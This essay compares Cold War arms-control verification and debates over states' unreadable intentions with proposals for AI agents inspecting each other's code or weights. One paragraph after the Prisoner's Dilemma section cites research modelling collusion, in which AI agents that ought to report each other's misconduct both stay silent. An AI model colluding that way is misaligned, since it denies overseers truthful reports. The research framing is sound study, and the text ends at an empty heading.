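# Unverifiable intentions in Cold War arms control and mutual inspection by AI agents

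## The comparison and the concepts it needs

Mutual inspection by AI agents is a proposal for making promises between AI systems believable. Before two agents bargain, each reads the other's code or studies a copy of the other, and so learns how it will behave. Human rivals have never been able to inspect each other this way. During the Cold War, American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos and analysts could count them year by year, but no instrument could show whether Soviet leaders planned to fire the missiles or what would lead them to do it. Unlike a government's intentions, whatever disposes an AI agent to keep or break an agreement is stored in a computer file, which another agent might be able to read.

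*Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that people have partial access to each other's intentions through tone of voice, body language and facial expression, and that they add costlier devices such as contracts, treaties and audits to make their commitments credible. By contrast, programs that read each other's source code can, in theory, be fully transparent to one another. Levine also describes a large obstacle to this in practice, which is that current training methods produce systems whose internal workings even their own engineers often cannot follow. A system's owner could therefore hand over its file, but an inspector might not be able to find an intention in it.

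The line between humans and machines is not perfectly sharp either. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that one company can read another's bylaws, much as one program can read another's source code. But the people who carry out bylaws can also ignore them. A program follows its written rules much more closely, provided that the program shown is the one that will run.

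### Where the proposal came from

Early writers on AI safety often expected advanced AI to rest on a clean theory of intelligence, with goals that someone could write down compactly. According to *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä's survey of how AI systems might make binding commitments, two such systems would have little trouble understanding each other, and "reading each other's source code" became a common shorthand for that understanding.

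One early example is *trade or merge?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list in which the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that two AIs might do better to merge into a new AI than to trade. Trading partners would have to guard against each other indefinitely, whereas merging AIs would only have to check the new system while they built it. Dai thought this looked much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Doubt about whether inspection can work is therefore about as old as the idea itself. The post dates from September 2008 or earlier, since Dai (2008) refers to it that month in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Game theorists had also arrived at a similar idea. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program, an area that Critch and colleagues call open-source game theory.

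*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) turned the shorthand into a research topic. The agenda, written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict among advanced AI systems, has a section on credibility. In the version serialized by the Effective Altruism Foundation, credibility is the question of whether one agent has grounds to expect another to act as it has announced. Clifton expected changes in agents' ability to verify one another's internal workings to affect which commitments others could believe. Clifton also asked what could be learned from past schemes of mutual auditing in arms control, such as the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let one another fly over their territory to observe military activity.

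The agenda also gives grounds for doubt, since AIs lack the signals, such as visible anger, that evolution gave humans for showing what they mean to do. Leskelä adds that if training keeps producing large, messy systems, those systems may stay as opaque to each other as human brains are. In that case, humans could even be better at credible honesty than AIs from separate training runs, because humans share an evolutionary history.

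In September 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni made the proposal more concrete in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts about conflict between artificial general intelligences (AIs with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities). They suggested that an agent could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it. Even an inspector who cannot understand the copy's internals can place it in a staged situation where betrayal would benefit it, watch what it does, then reset it and try another situation. During the Cold War, nobody could test a copy of the Politburo in this way.

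Researchers have since begun to test simple versions of mutual inspection. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), agents built on large language models write their strategies as Python programs and exchange them before play, so each program receives the opponent's source code as input. The agents reveal only a program written for one game. Most of the difficulty of mutual inspection is in examining the far larger model that wrote the program, which the agents do not reveal.

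### Capability, intention and verification

An actor's capabilities are what it has or can do, such as the missiles a state holds or the tasks an AI can perform. Its intentions are what it plans to do with them, now or later. The same capability can serve very different intentions. In Levine's example, a drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal.

Levine accepts that calculators and compilers have no intentions, only operators who do, and some readers will say the same of all software. For AI agents he recommends what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means describing a system in terms of goals and beliefs where that helps predict its behavior. On that view, a claim about an AI agent's intention is a claim about what it would do in the situations that matter, for example whether it would keep a ceasefire once its counterpart had disarmed.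 The argument for inspection does not require the agent to have an inner life.

Verification means gathering evidence that another party is keeping to an agreement or that its claim is true. Where governments cannot verify intentions, they rely on signals. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studies how governments and companies convey their intentions about AI through costly signals, meaning words or actions that would leave a bluffer worse off. It warns that officials may misread such signals when they lack the context to judge them. The sender chooses the signal, and the receiver has to infer the plan from it. Mutual inspection by AI agents would examine the plan itself, or at least the mechanism that generates it.

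For most current AI agents, that mechanism is a neural network, and its weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The older phrase "source code" is a little misleading here. Engineers write the code that runs a network, but training sets the weights, so two networks with identical code and different weights can behave entirely differently. The theory of mutual inspection mostly ignores this distinction. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use "program" for any device that carries out a player's choices in view of the other players, including software code, model weights, company bylaws and constitutions. This broad definition is convenient for proving theorems, but a page of code and a file of many billions of numbers pose very different problems for an inspector.

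### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of a promise that nobody has reason to keep is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In an arms race, which Clifton gives as a prominent application, cooperating means disarming and defecting means building up. With the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues use, the game looks like this, with A's payoff first in each cell:

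| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 0, when each could have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

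A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. The two outcomes in which only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because the cooperator could move from −1 to 0 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 0 to −1. This holds even if both players promise beforehand to cooperate, because each would still do better by breaking the promise.

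The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. Clifton's version gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3, and the same reasoning applies. Clifton also separates two motives for defecting, which helps show what inspection could do. Greed is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, which is 3 − 2 = 1 in the earlier version. Fear is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector, which is 0 − (−1) = 1 in that version.

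Suppose A inspects B and learns for certain that B will cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this removes A's fear but not A's greed, because A still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, another game in Clifton's agenda, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, a lone defector gets 2, a lone cooperator gets 0, and mutual defection gives each player 1. Nobody gains by betraying a cooperator in this game, so fear is the only obstacle to cooperation, and the same inspection would remove it. The value of simply knowing the other side's intentions therefore depends greatly on which game a rivalry resembles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the knowledge helps only when the intention is conditional, so that B will cooperate if and only if B can see that A will too. Programs that read other programs can carry out such plans.

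"Cooperation" here means only that the two players benefit each other. Duclaux and colleagues use the same game to model collusion, in which two AI agents that ought to report each other's misconduct both stay silent. They ask how much agents can know about one another before an overseer should worry.

### Why war is puzzling

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the good outcome is obvious but hard to stick to. Rivals in a real dispute also have to find a division that both will accept. Most later work on bargaining and war, including Clifton's, builds on the model of this problem in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

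Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p. Whoever wins, the war causes losses of a to A and b to B, measured in the same units as the prize. Fighting is then worth p − a to A on average, and 1 − p − b to B. Suppose a peaceful split would give A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A prefers the split to war if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, or equivalently if x is less than p + b. Both therefore prefer the split to war if x lies between p − a and p + b. This interval is called the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total losses from war, so the range is not empty as long as war causes some loss.

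In Fearon's illustration, two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. If side A's chance of winning rises to 70 percent, the range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war moves from $30–$70 to $50–$90 but stays the same width. A stronger state should therefore get a better deal, but its strength alone gives no reason for a war.

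War is puzzling because the two sides could have agreed beforehand to whatever settlement it ends in and avoided the losses from fighting. Fearon argues that several familiar explanations don't solve this puzzle. The lack of a world government explains why nobody stops states from fighting, but not why they would choose to divide a prize by war when they could divide it with smaller losses. It is also not enough that each side expects to gain more from war than it loses. In the $100 example, war is worth $30 to each side, but both would get more from a deal.

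The result assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, that neither side prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share of the same average value, and that the two sides can divide the prize finely or make up the difference with side payments. Fearon considers all three assumptions fairly mild. He also sets aside leaders who act irrationally and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Both kinds of leader may account for a good many real wars, which the model does not cover.

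Fearon finds two main explanations for war between rational states: private information that states have incentives to misrepresent, and commitment problems. He considers a third, prizes that the parties cannot divide, less compelling. Private information means facts about a state's strength or willingness to fight that the other side does not know. If each side in the $100 example privately felt sure of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. They could share what they know, but a state that gets a better deal by looking strong has an incentive to exaggerate. A commitment problem arises when a peaceful deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now to keep it. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple example.

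Both explanations depend on something that one party cannot see or trust in the other, so mutual inspection looks promising. How much conflict would remain if agents could read each other perfectly? How much of the benefit of inspection would be left given false copies, deliberate disguise and neural networks that no inspector can fully interpret?

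## How the superpowers checked weapons, and why only in part

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could usually limit a weapon by treaty only if each could check what the other had. At first they could check very little. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each side would let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected it as a cover for spying (Coe and Vaynman 2019, appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). Photo-reconnaissance satellites later gave each side much of the same information without needing the other's permission.

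### Counting from orbit

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which it uses to monitor a treaty from outside the other side's territory. The United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on them to check the agreements they signed in Moscow in May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which covered offensive weapons, barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). It also limited the United States to 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union to 950 on 62. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to deliberately hide anything from them, although neither had to change how it already built its weapons.

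The *Interim Agreement* limited launchers because, as Coe and Vaynman explain, American satellites could reliably detect silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves. A limit on launchers is only a rough substitute for a limit on missiles. Larger silos could have held larger missiles, so the negotiators agreed that silos could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent, but they failed to agree on what counted as a heavy missile. To get the deal signed, the United States dropped its demand for a ban on mobile land-based launchers, which are much harder to count from above. The agreement set no limit on warheads, and it let both sides replace old missiles with better ones.

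The two governments had discussed a similar deal in 1964, when the United States proposed freezing missile numbers and checking the freeze with extensive inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union refused. It also had fewer missiles at the time, so a freeze would have kept it behind. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success of SALT I to better satellites, which made inspectors unnecessary.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, put more weight on a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so American analysts struggled to tell the two programs apart even after finding the sites. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting its ICBMs in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. They argue that this shift happened independently of any improvement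 in satellites. I see no need to choose between the two accounts.

 A sharper camera is little help when two objects look alike, and a visible difference is little help without a camera.

### Counting on the ground

Satellites could not provide the same checks on the weapons covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. These missiles were smaller than ICBMs, and their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any facility that might help make them. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then began to worry that the same rules would let Soviet inspectors see stealth technology and advanced radar in the United States. Critics inside the government called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal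 because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant.

The second round produced a narrower form of inspection. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages and different second stages. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory's exit that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, but revealed little else about the permitted ones. Soviet officials still watched it closely, and later complained that its images were several centimeters larger than the treaty allowed.

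The final treaty combined satellites with each side's reports on its own missiles and several kinds of on-site inspection. Such reports make inspection much easier, because inspectors can compare a declared number with what they find at a site instead of searching a whole country. Inspectors checked the starting numbers, watched missiles being destroyed, confirmed that sites had closed and made visits at short notice. Each side also kept a permanent watch at the gate of one of the other's factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Vaynman and Volpe add that the treaty phased out inspections after a set period, which limited how much either side could learn about the other's forces.

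The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) introduced on-site inspection of long-range nuclear weapons. Its last successor, New START (2010), limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 launchers and 1,550 warheads on deployed weapons, according to Good Authority's *Good to Know as New START Expires, What's Next*. It did not limit warheads in storage. The treaty provided for 18 inspections and two data exchanges a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*.

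The two governments suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia formally suspended inspections and data exchanges, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, which left American and Russian arsenals without legally binding limits for the first time in decades. A week later Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Each country can still count the other's silos by satellite, but no inspector now checks how many warheads the missiles carry. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*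 (2026) reports.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a very large biological weapons program. National technical means were poorly suited to finding the program. A missile silo is a large structure with one purpose, whereas many disease agents are microscopic and have peaceful as well as military uses.

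A different Soviet violation shows how much the type of weapon matters. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Americans argued publicly about how to respond while the Soviet Union was still a party to the treaty, and the two governments negotiated the INF Treaty with the dispute unresolved, as Egel and Vaynman (2021) describe in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. A government can protest, retaliate or bargain over a violation only if it knows about it.

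In 1991, the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the convention, even though the discovery of the Soviet biological program had just shown how badly it needed to see into Soviet laboratories. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whom Coe and Vaynman quote, attribute this mainly to a wish to protect America's own biodefense program from inspection.

### Two conditions for a deal

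Coe and Vaynman built a model to explain choices of this kind. They begin with Fearon's puzzle about war. An arms race, like war, is expensive, so both sides should prefer an agreement that gives them the same result without the expense. The lack of such agreements is usually explained by each side's fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman consider this explanation incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in.

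In the model, state A does the monitoring and state B might arm. In each round, A either takes a step against B that uses up resources, such as an attack or a buildup of its own, or offers B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to admit A's monitors, accepts or rejects the offer, and can then secretly try to arm. An attempt uses some of B's resources and may fail. If it fails, A may still detect it, and is more likely to if B has admitted monitors. If it succeeds, everyone can see B's new strength, and A has to offer B more from then on. In a deal, B agrees not to arm in return for a better share.

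In an example with invented numbers, the disputed good is worth 100 over time. War today would leave A with 70 and B with 20, and destroy the other 10. If B managed to arm, its position would be worth 70. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 1 and succeeds 10 percent of the time. For simplicity, the example leaves out the model's discount on future rounds.

A needs to see enough to deter B from cheating. An attempt to arm gives B an average of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 more than the 20 it would get from war. A deal can give B at most 10 more than that 20, because war would destroy only 10. B loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. If A detects failed attempts with probability τ, B's chance of losing the reward is 0.1 + 0.9τ. B will therefore keep the deal only if 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) is at least 4, so τ must be at least one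 third. The general condition is (λ + (1 − λ)τ)S ≥ λG − k, where λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, S is the value that a deal saves, G is the gain from being armed and k is the cost of trying. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If A's satellites alone can meet it, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors, as they did in SALT I.

Suppose A's satellites would detect only one failed attempt in five. B would then have to admit inspectors, who might also learn where its bases are weak and so make war more attractive to A. B can always expel them and arm openly, which is worth 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 24. A deal must therefore give B at least 24, which leaves at most 76 for A. If what the inspectors learn raises the value of war for A from 70 to more than 76, A will do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. B can foresee this, so it will refuse to admit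 them. This limit on how much inspectors may reveal is called the security requirement.

More access helps A deter cheating but makes B less safe, which is the transparency–security trade-off. A deal with inspectors is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements. If the access A needs to deter cheating would raise A's value of war to 80, for example, no such level exists.

The model also implies, surprisingly, that if inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, even with imperfect monitoring and a strong temptation to cheat. On this account, the main obstacle to arms control is a commitment problem, because the inspecting side, A, cannot bind itself not to exploit what it learns.

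### Evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, which American officials took as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, who rely heavily on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but visits there would have revealed how his guards protected him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. The office that concealed the weapons programs also handled his personal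 security, and on captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

This is good evidence about why Iraq obstructed inspections. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That claim is harder to establish because it depends on their premise that the United States wanted to overthrow Saddam largely because of the weapons.

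Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Intrusive inspection had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept it at home. The head of the Royal Navy's ministry worried that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and the guarantee would lose its value if France saw how weak British forces were.

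American officials recognized the same problem early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Soviet leaders changed their minds about this risk in the 1980s. In August 1986, during a debate about inspecting conventional forces in Europe, the head of the Soviet General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorganization of Soviet divisions. The politicians in the room outvoted him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the military without greatly changing the balance of power.

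That episode also points to a weakness in the theory. Soviet leaders came to judge the danger differently between 1983 and 1987, though Soviet secrets were no less valuable. If the severity of the trade-off depends on what leaders believe, outsiders will find it easier to explain an agreement afterward than to predict one. The negotiating record can also be misleading. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

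Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model simplifies by assuming that B is either open or closed to monitoring, that A never receives a false alarm, and that monitoring costs nothing. They expect more realistic assumptions to leave the main result intact, though frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain. The model also omits the option of restricting civilian technology to make weapons easier to spot. They could not examine every possible Cold War bargain, so they compared two pairs of negotiations, and they had limited access to internal Soviet discussions. The arms races in their three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows how much was at stake but not how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

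They suggest that the trade-off could be avoided by giving access to a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might not trust it.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe ask which weapons make the trade-off worst. They consider how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. A weapon that looks civilian requires closer inspection, and if the technology is also in use almost everywhere, that inspection will expose many things besides the weapon. Vaynman and Volpe apply this to 24 military technologies and divide some into periods, which gives 29 cases.

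| | Narrow range of uses | In use throughout the military or the economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to tell from civilian technology** | ICBMs since 1970: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships, combat aircraft: treaties rely on national technical means or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell from civilian technology** | Production of nuclear material: treaties require intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Biotechnology since 1953, spacecraft since 1970, drones, cyber weapons: treaties almost always fail |

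A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. That is why many governments have accepted inspectors under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968.

Spacecraft present both difficulties, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and American negotiators had no good way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about other American activities in space.

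Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". Five of their cases fall into it, and only one of those, biotechnology, produced a treaty, the 1972 convention, which had no working means of verification. Five cases is a small sample, and they do not claim that technology alone decides whether governments cooperate. They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, because the features that mark a system as military may be hidden in its code.

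### When rivals accept intrusive checks

The superpowers rejected intrusive inspections of intermediate-range missiles in 1983 but accepted them in 1987, so the type of weapon cannot fully explain their decisions. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) looks to domestic politics for an explanation, drawing on a catalog of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that new leaders, unrest or other upheavals make a rival harder to read, and that this uncertainty can make an agreement more likely.

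A government that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat will probably see no point in a treaty. If new leadership in the rival state brings that figure closer to 50 percent, the government may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive checks. Vaynman calls this "risking". A government that is 90 percent sure of its rival's restraint may see no need for a formal agreement. If it becomes less sure, it may want one with light monitoring, which Vaynman calls "hedging". In both cases the government monitors because it does not know what its rival will do.

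The INF Treaty is Vaynman's opening example of risking. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to limit their weapons. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped bring about the treaty. This case cannot show whether she is right, because the Soviets changed their minds about secrecy in the same years that the new factory sensor arrived. Reagan could sign without his advisers resolving their argument, because inspectors could count missiles whatever Gorbachev intended.

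## Why intentions stayed out of reach

Satellites and inspectors could largely settle how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but officials in Washington argued throughout the Cold War about what it intended to do with them. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato thinks better intelligence would not have ended the argument. He argues that great powers can almost never be confident that their rivals' medium- to long-term plans are peaceful. He set out this case in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (winter 2014/15), summarized it in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), and developed it in a book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021).

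### More than a shortage of spies

Rosato's argument begins with how few people know a state's plans for using force against a major rival. Those people want to keep the plans secret, and even in a democracy they can lie if someone presses them. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what the state declares, what its interests seem to be and how it has acted.

Rosato argues that evidence about a state's intentions nearly always fits both peaceful and aggressive plans. A state that wants only to be safe may pursue safety peacefully or by destroying its rivals, so other states can't infer its plan even if they know its goal. Joining an international institution proves little, because nobody can force a powerful state to obey the rules. A deep cut in weapons would be stronger evidence, but states rarely make one because it would leave them vulnerable. Threatening behavior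 is ambiguous too, because peaceful states have a reason to look aggressive, which may deter attackers.

A well-placed spy could get around the secrecy, but even secret documents might not show what a state intended. Historians have had the documents and the benefit of hindsight, and they still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance in Europe. Some of the intentions a rival most needed to know had also not been formed yet, so no spy could discover them. Whether Moscow would keep a treaty ten years later depended partly on leaders who had not yet taken office, and on technologies and alliances that nobody had foreseen.

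Irfan (2023), in a review of *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, asks whether states have intentions in the way people do, and how the minds of several leaders produce one plan. Irfan offers this as a criticism, but it probably strengthens Rosato's pessimism. In the August 1986 debate about inspections, the head of the Soviet General Staff and the politicians wanted opposite things, so even a spy who knew everyone's private opinion would have had to guess who would win.

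### Signals, indices and Bayes' rule

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence about an actor's plans into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or action, such as a promise of peace, that a deceiver can produce as easily as an honest actor. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that an index is something observers believe an actor cannot convincingly fake, because the actor would have to give up too much to fake it or because it is too closely tied to the actor's nature.

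Whether something counts as an index depends on what the observer believes about the world. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) gives the example of unrest inside a rival state. An official who thinks governments start wars to distract people from trouble at home will read riots as a warning of aggression, and will trust the warning because a government is unlikely to stage riots for show. An official without that theory will learn nothing from the riots. Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices. A deceiver that knows which trait observers rely on has a reason to manipulate it.

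Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose an observer thinks a rival is equally likely to be benign or hostile. A benign rival would cut its forces with probability 0.8, and a hostile one with probability 0.3. If the rival makes the cut, the probability that it is benign becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

If the rival makes no cut, the probability that it is benign falls to 0.10 / 0.45, or about 0.22. If a hostile rival fully imitates a benign one, it also cuts with probability 0.8, and the probability after a cut is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5, the same as before the cut. Satellite images would show the same number of tanks leaving in both cases. A cut is evidence of benign intentions only to the extent that a hostile rival would have been less likely to make it.

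Repeated cuts may add little evidence. A hostile government that has decided to wait until it is stronger will make every cut for the same reason. If each kind of government picks one policy and sticks to it, three cuts provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.73. If each cut were instead a separate piece of evidence, the probability would rise to 0.88 after the second and 0.95 after the third.

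### How much confidence is enough

Four scholars responded to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd are known for arguing that states can learn about each other through costly actions, while Mark Haas and John Owen have studied the role of ideology and domestic institutions. The dispute is largely about what evidence has to achieve. Rosato asks whether it can make a state confident that its rival is peaceful, and concludes that it almost never can. His critics consider evidence useful if it shifts the probabilities enough to change what a sensible government should do.

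How confident a state must be that its rival is benign before it cooperates depends on the stakes. In one version of the Stag Hunt, a benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from betraying a cooperator, 0 from mutual defection and −1 from being betrayed. If t is the probability that the rival is benign and will cooperate, cooperating is worth 2t − (1 − t) on average and defecting is worth t, so cooperating is better when t is above one half. The cut in the Bayes example, which raised t to 0.73, would be enough. If being betrayed gave the state −9 instead, t would have to be above 0.9, and the same cut would not be enough. Rosato's argument is therefore strongest where a mistake could be fatal, as with a surprise nuclear attack.

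Kydd's solution is to start with smaller stakes. In his model, two players meet twice and can use the first meeting to learn about each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the model into a laboratory game. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for betraying a cooperator, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing if betrayed. A hostile player earned $1 for betraying a cooperator and $0.67 for mutual cooperation. The first round used the same payoffs, multiplied by a weight that the experimenters varied from 0.2 to 2.

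Suppose each player has a one-third chance of being benign, and benign players cooperate in the second round only with someone who cooperated in the first. A hostile player who fakes cooperation in the first round gives up $0.33 times the weight. In return, it has a one-third chance of meeting a benign player and earning $1 by betraying it in the second round, instead of $0.33. That chance is worth about $0.22 on average, so faking pays only if the weight is below two thirds. A benign player who cooperates in the first round gives up only about $0.11 times the weight, because cooperation pays off whenever the other player is benign too. It also gains $0.22 on average in the second round, so it will cooperate at any weight up to 2. When the weight is between two thirds and 2, benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not, so a player's first move shows which type it is.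 Kydd showed that such a range exists however little the players trust each other at the start.

The behavior of the 321 subjects, mostly undergraduates, changed in roughly the direction the model predicts, but by much less. Benign players sent under 60 percent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest, so signals that put more at risk were more reliable. Even at the stakes that worked best, only a little over 40 percent of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. When each player had a two-thirds chance of being benign, the figure peaked at 54 percent, while the model predicts 100 percent.

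Much of this failure came from excessive suspicion. In conditions where cooperating first would have been in their interest, benign players defected 43 percent of the time. Those who defected identified their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. The players were students playing for a dollar, so the result is limited evidence of what a cabinet would do. Still, it suggests that Rosato may describe the way many people behave, even where Kydd is right about what they should do.

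Governments also face obstacles that the game leaves out. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that peaceful aims are generally harder to prove than a willingness to fight. A public threat carries no risk for a leader who means it, because the penalty falls only on leaders who back down. But a peaceful state that cuts its forces becomes more vulnerable to everyone, including third parties. Peaceful states may therefore send only weak signals, which hostile states can copy. A rising power also has reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later.

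Yoder adds that an observer may not know what aim an action serves. In the 1930s, Germany presented its demands as an effort to unite ethnic Germans, which suggested that the demands would stop once they were united. Yoder nonetheless argues that reassurance is possible. A declining power could, for instance, withdraw from a region and see how its rival behaves with fewer constraints.

Rosato's 2021 book examines the cases that seem to count most against his argument, in which rivals supposedly came to trust each other, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the superpowers from 1985 to 1990. He argues that in every case both sides remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions. In Irfan's summary, Rosato holds that Britain stopped competing with the United States because it lacked the resources to compete everywhere, and that trust played little part.

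If Rosato is right about these cases, peace between two states is poor evidence that they trust each other. But the same cases weaken his prediction that uncertainty will make intense competition between the United States and China virtually inevitable, since Britain and the United States avoided war without trusting each other. Assuming the worst about a rival can also backfire. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) distinguishes greedy states, which a rival should deter, from insecure states, which need more careful handling because arming against them can frighten them into arming in turn.

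### Team B

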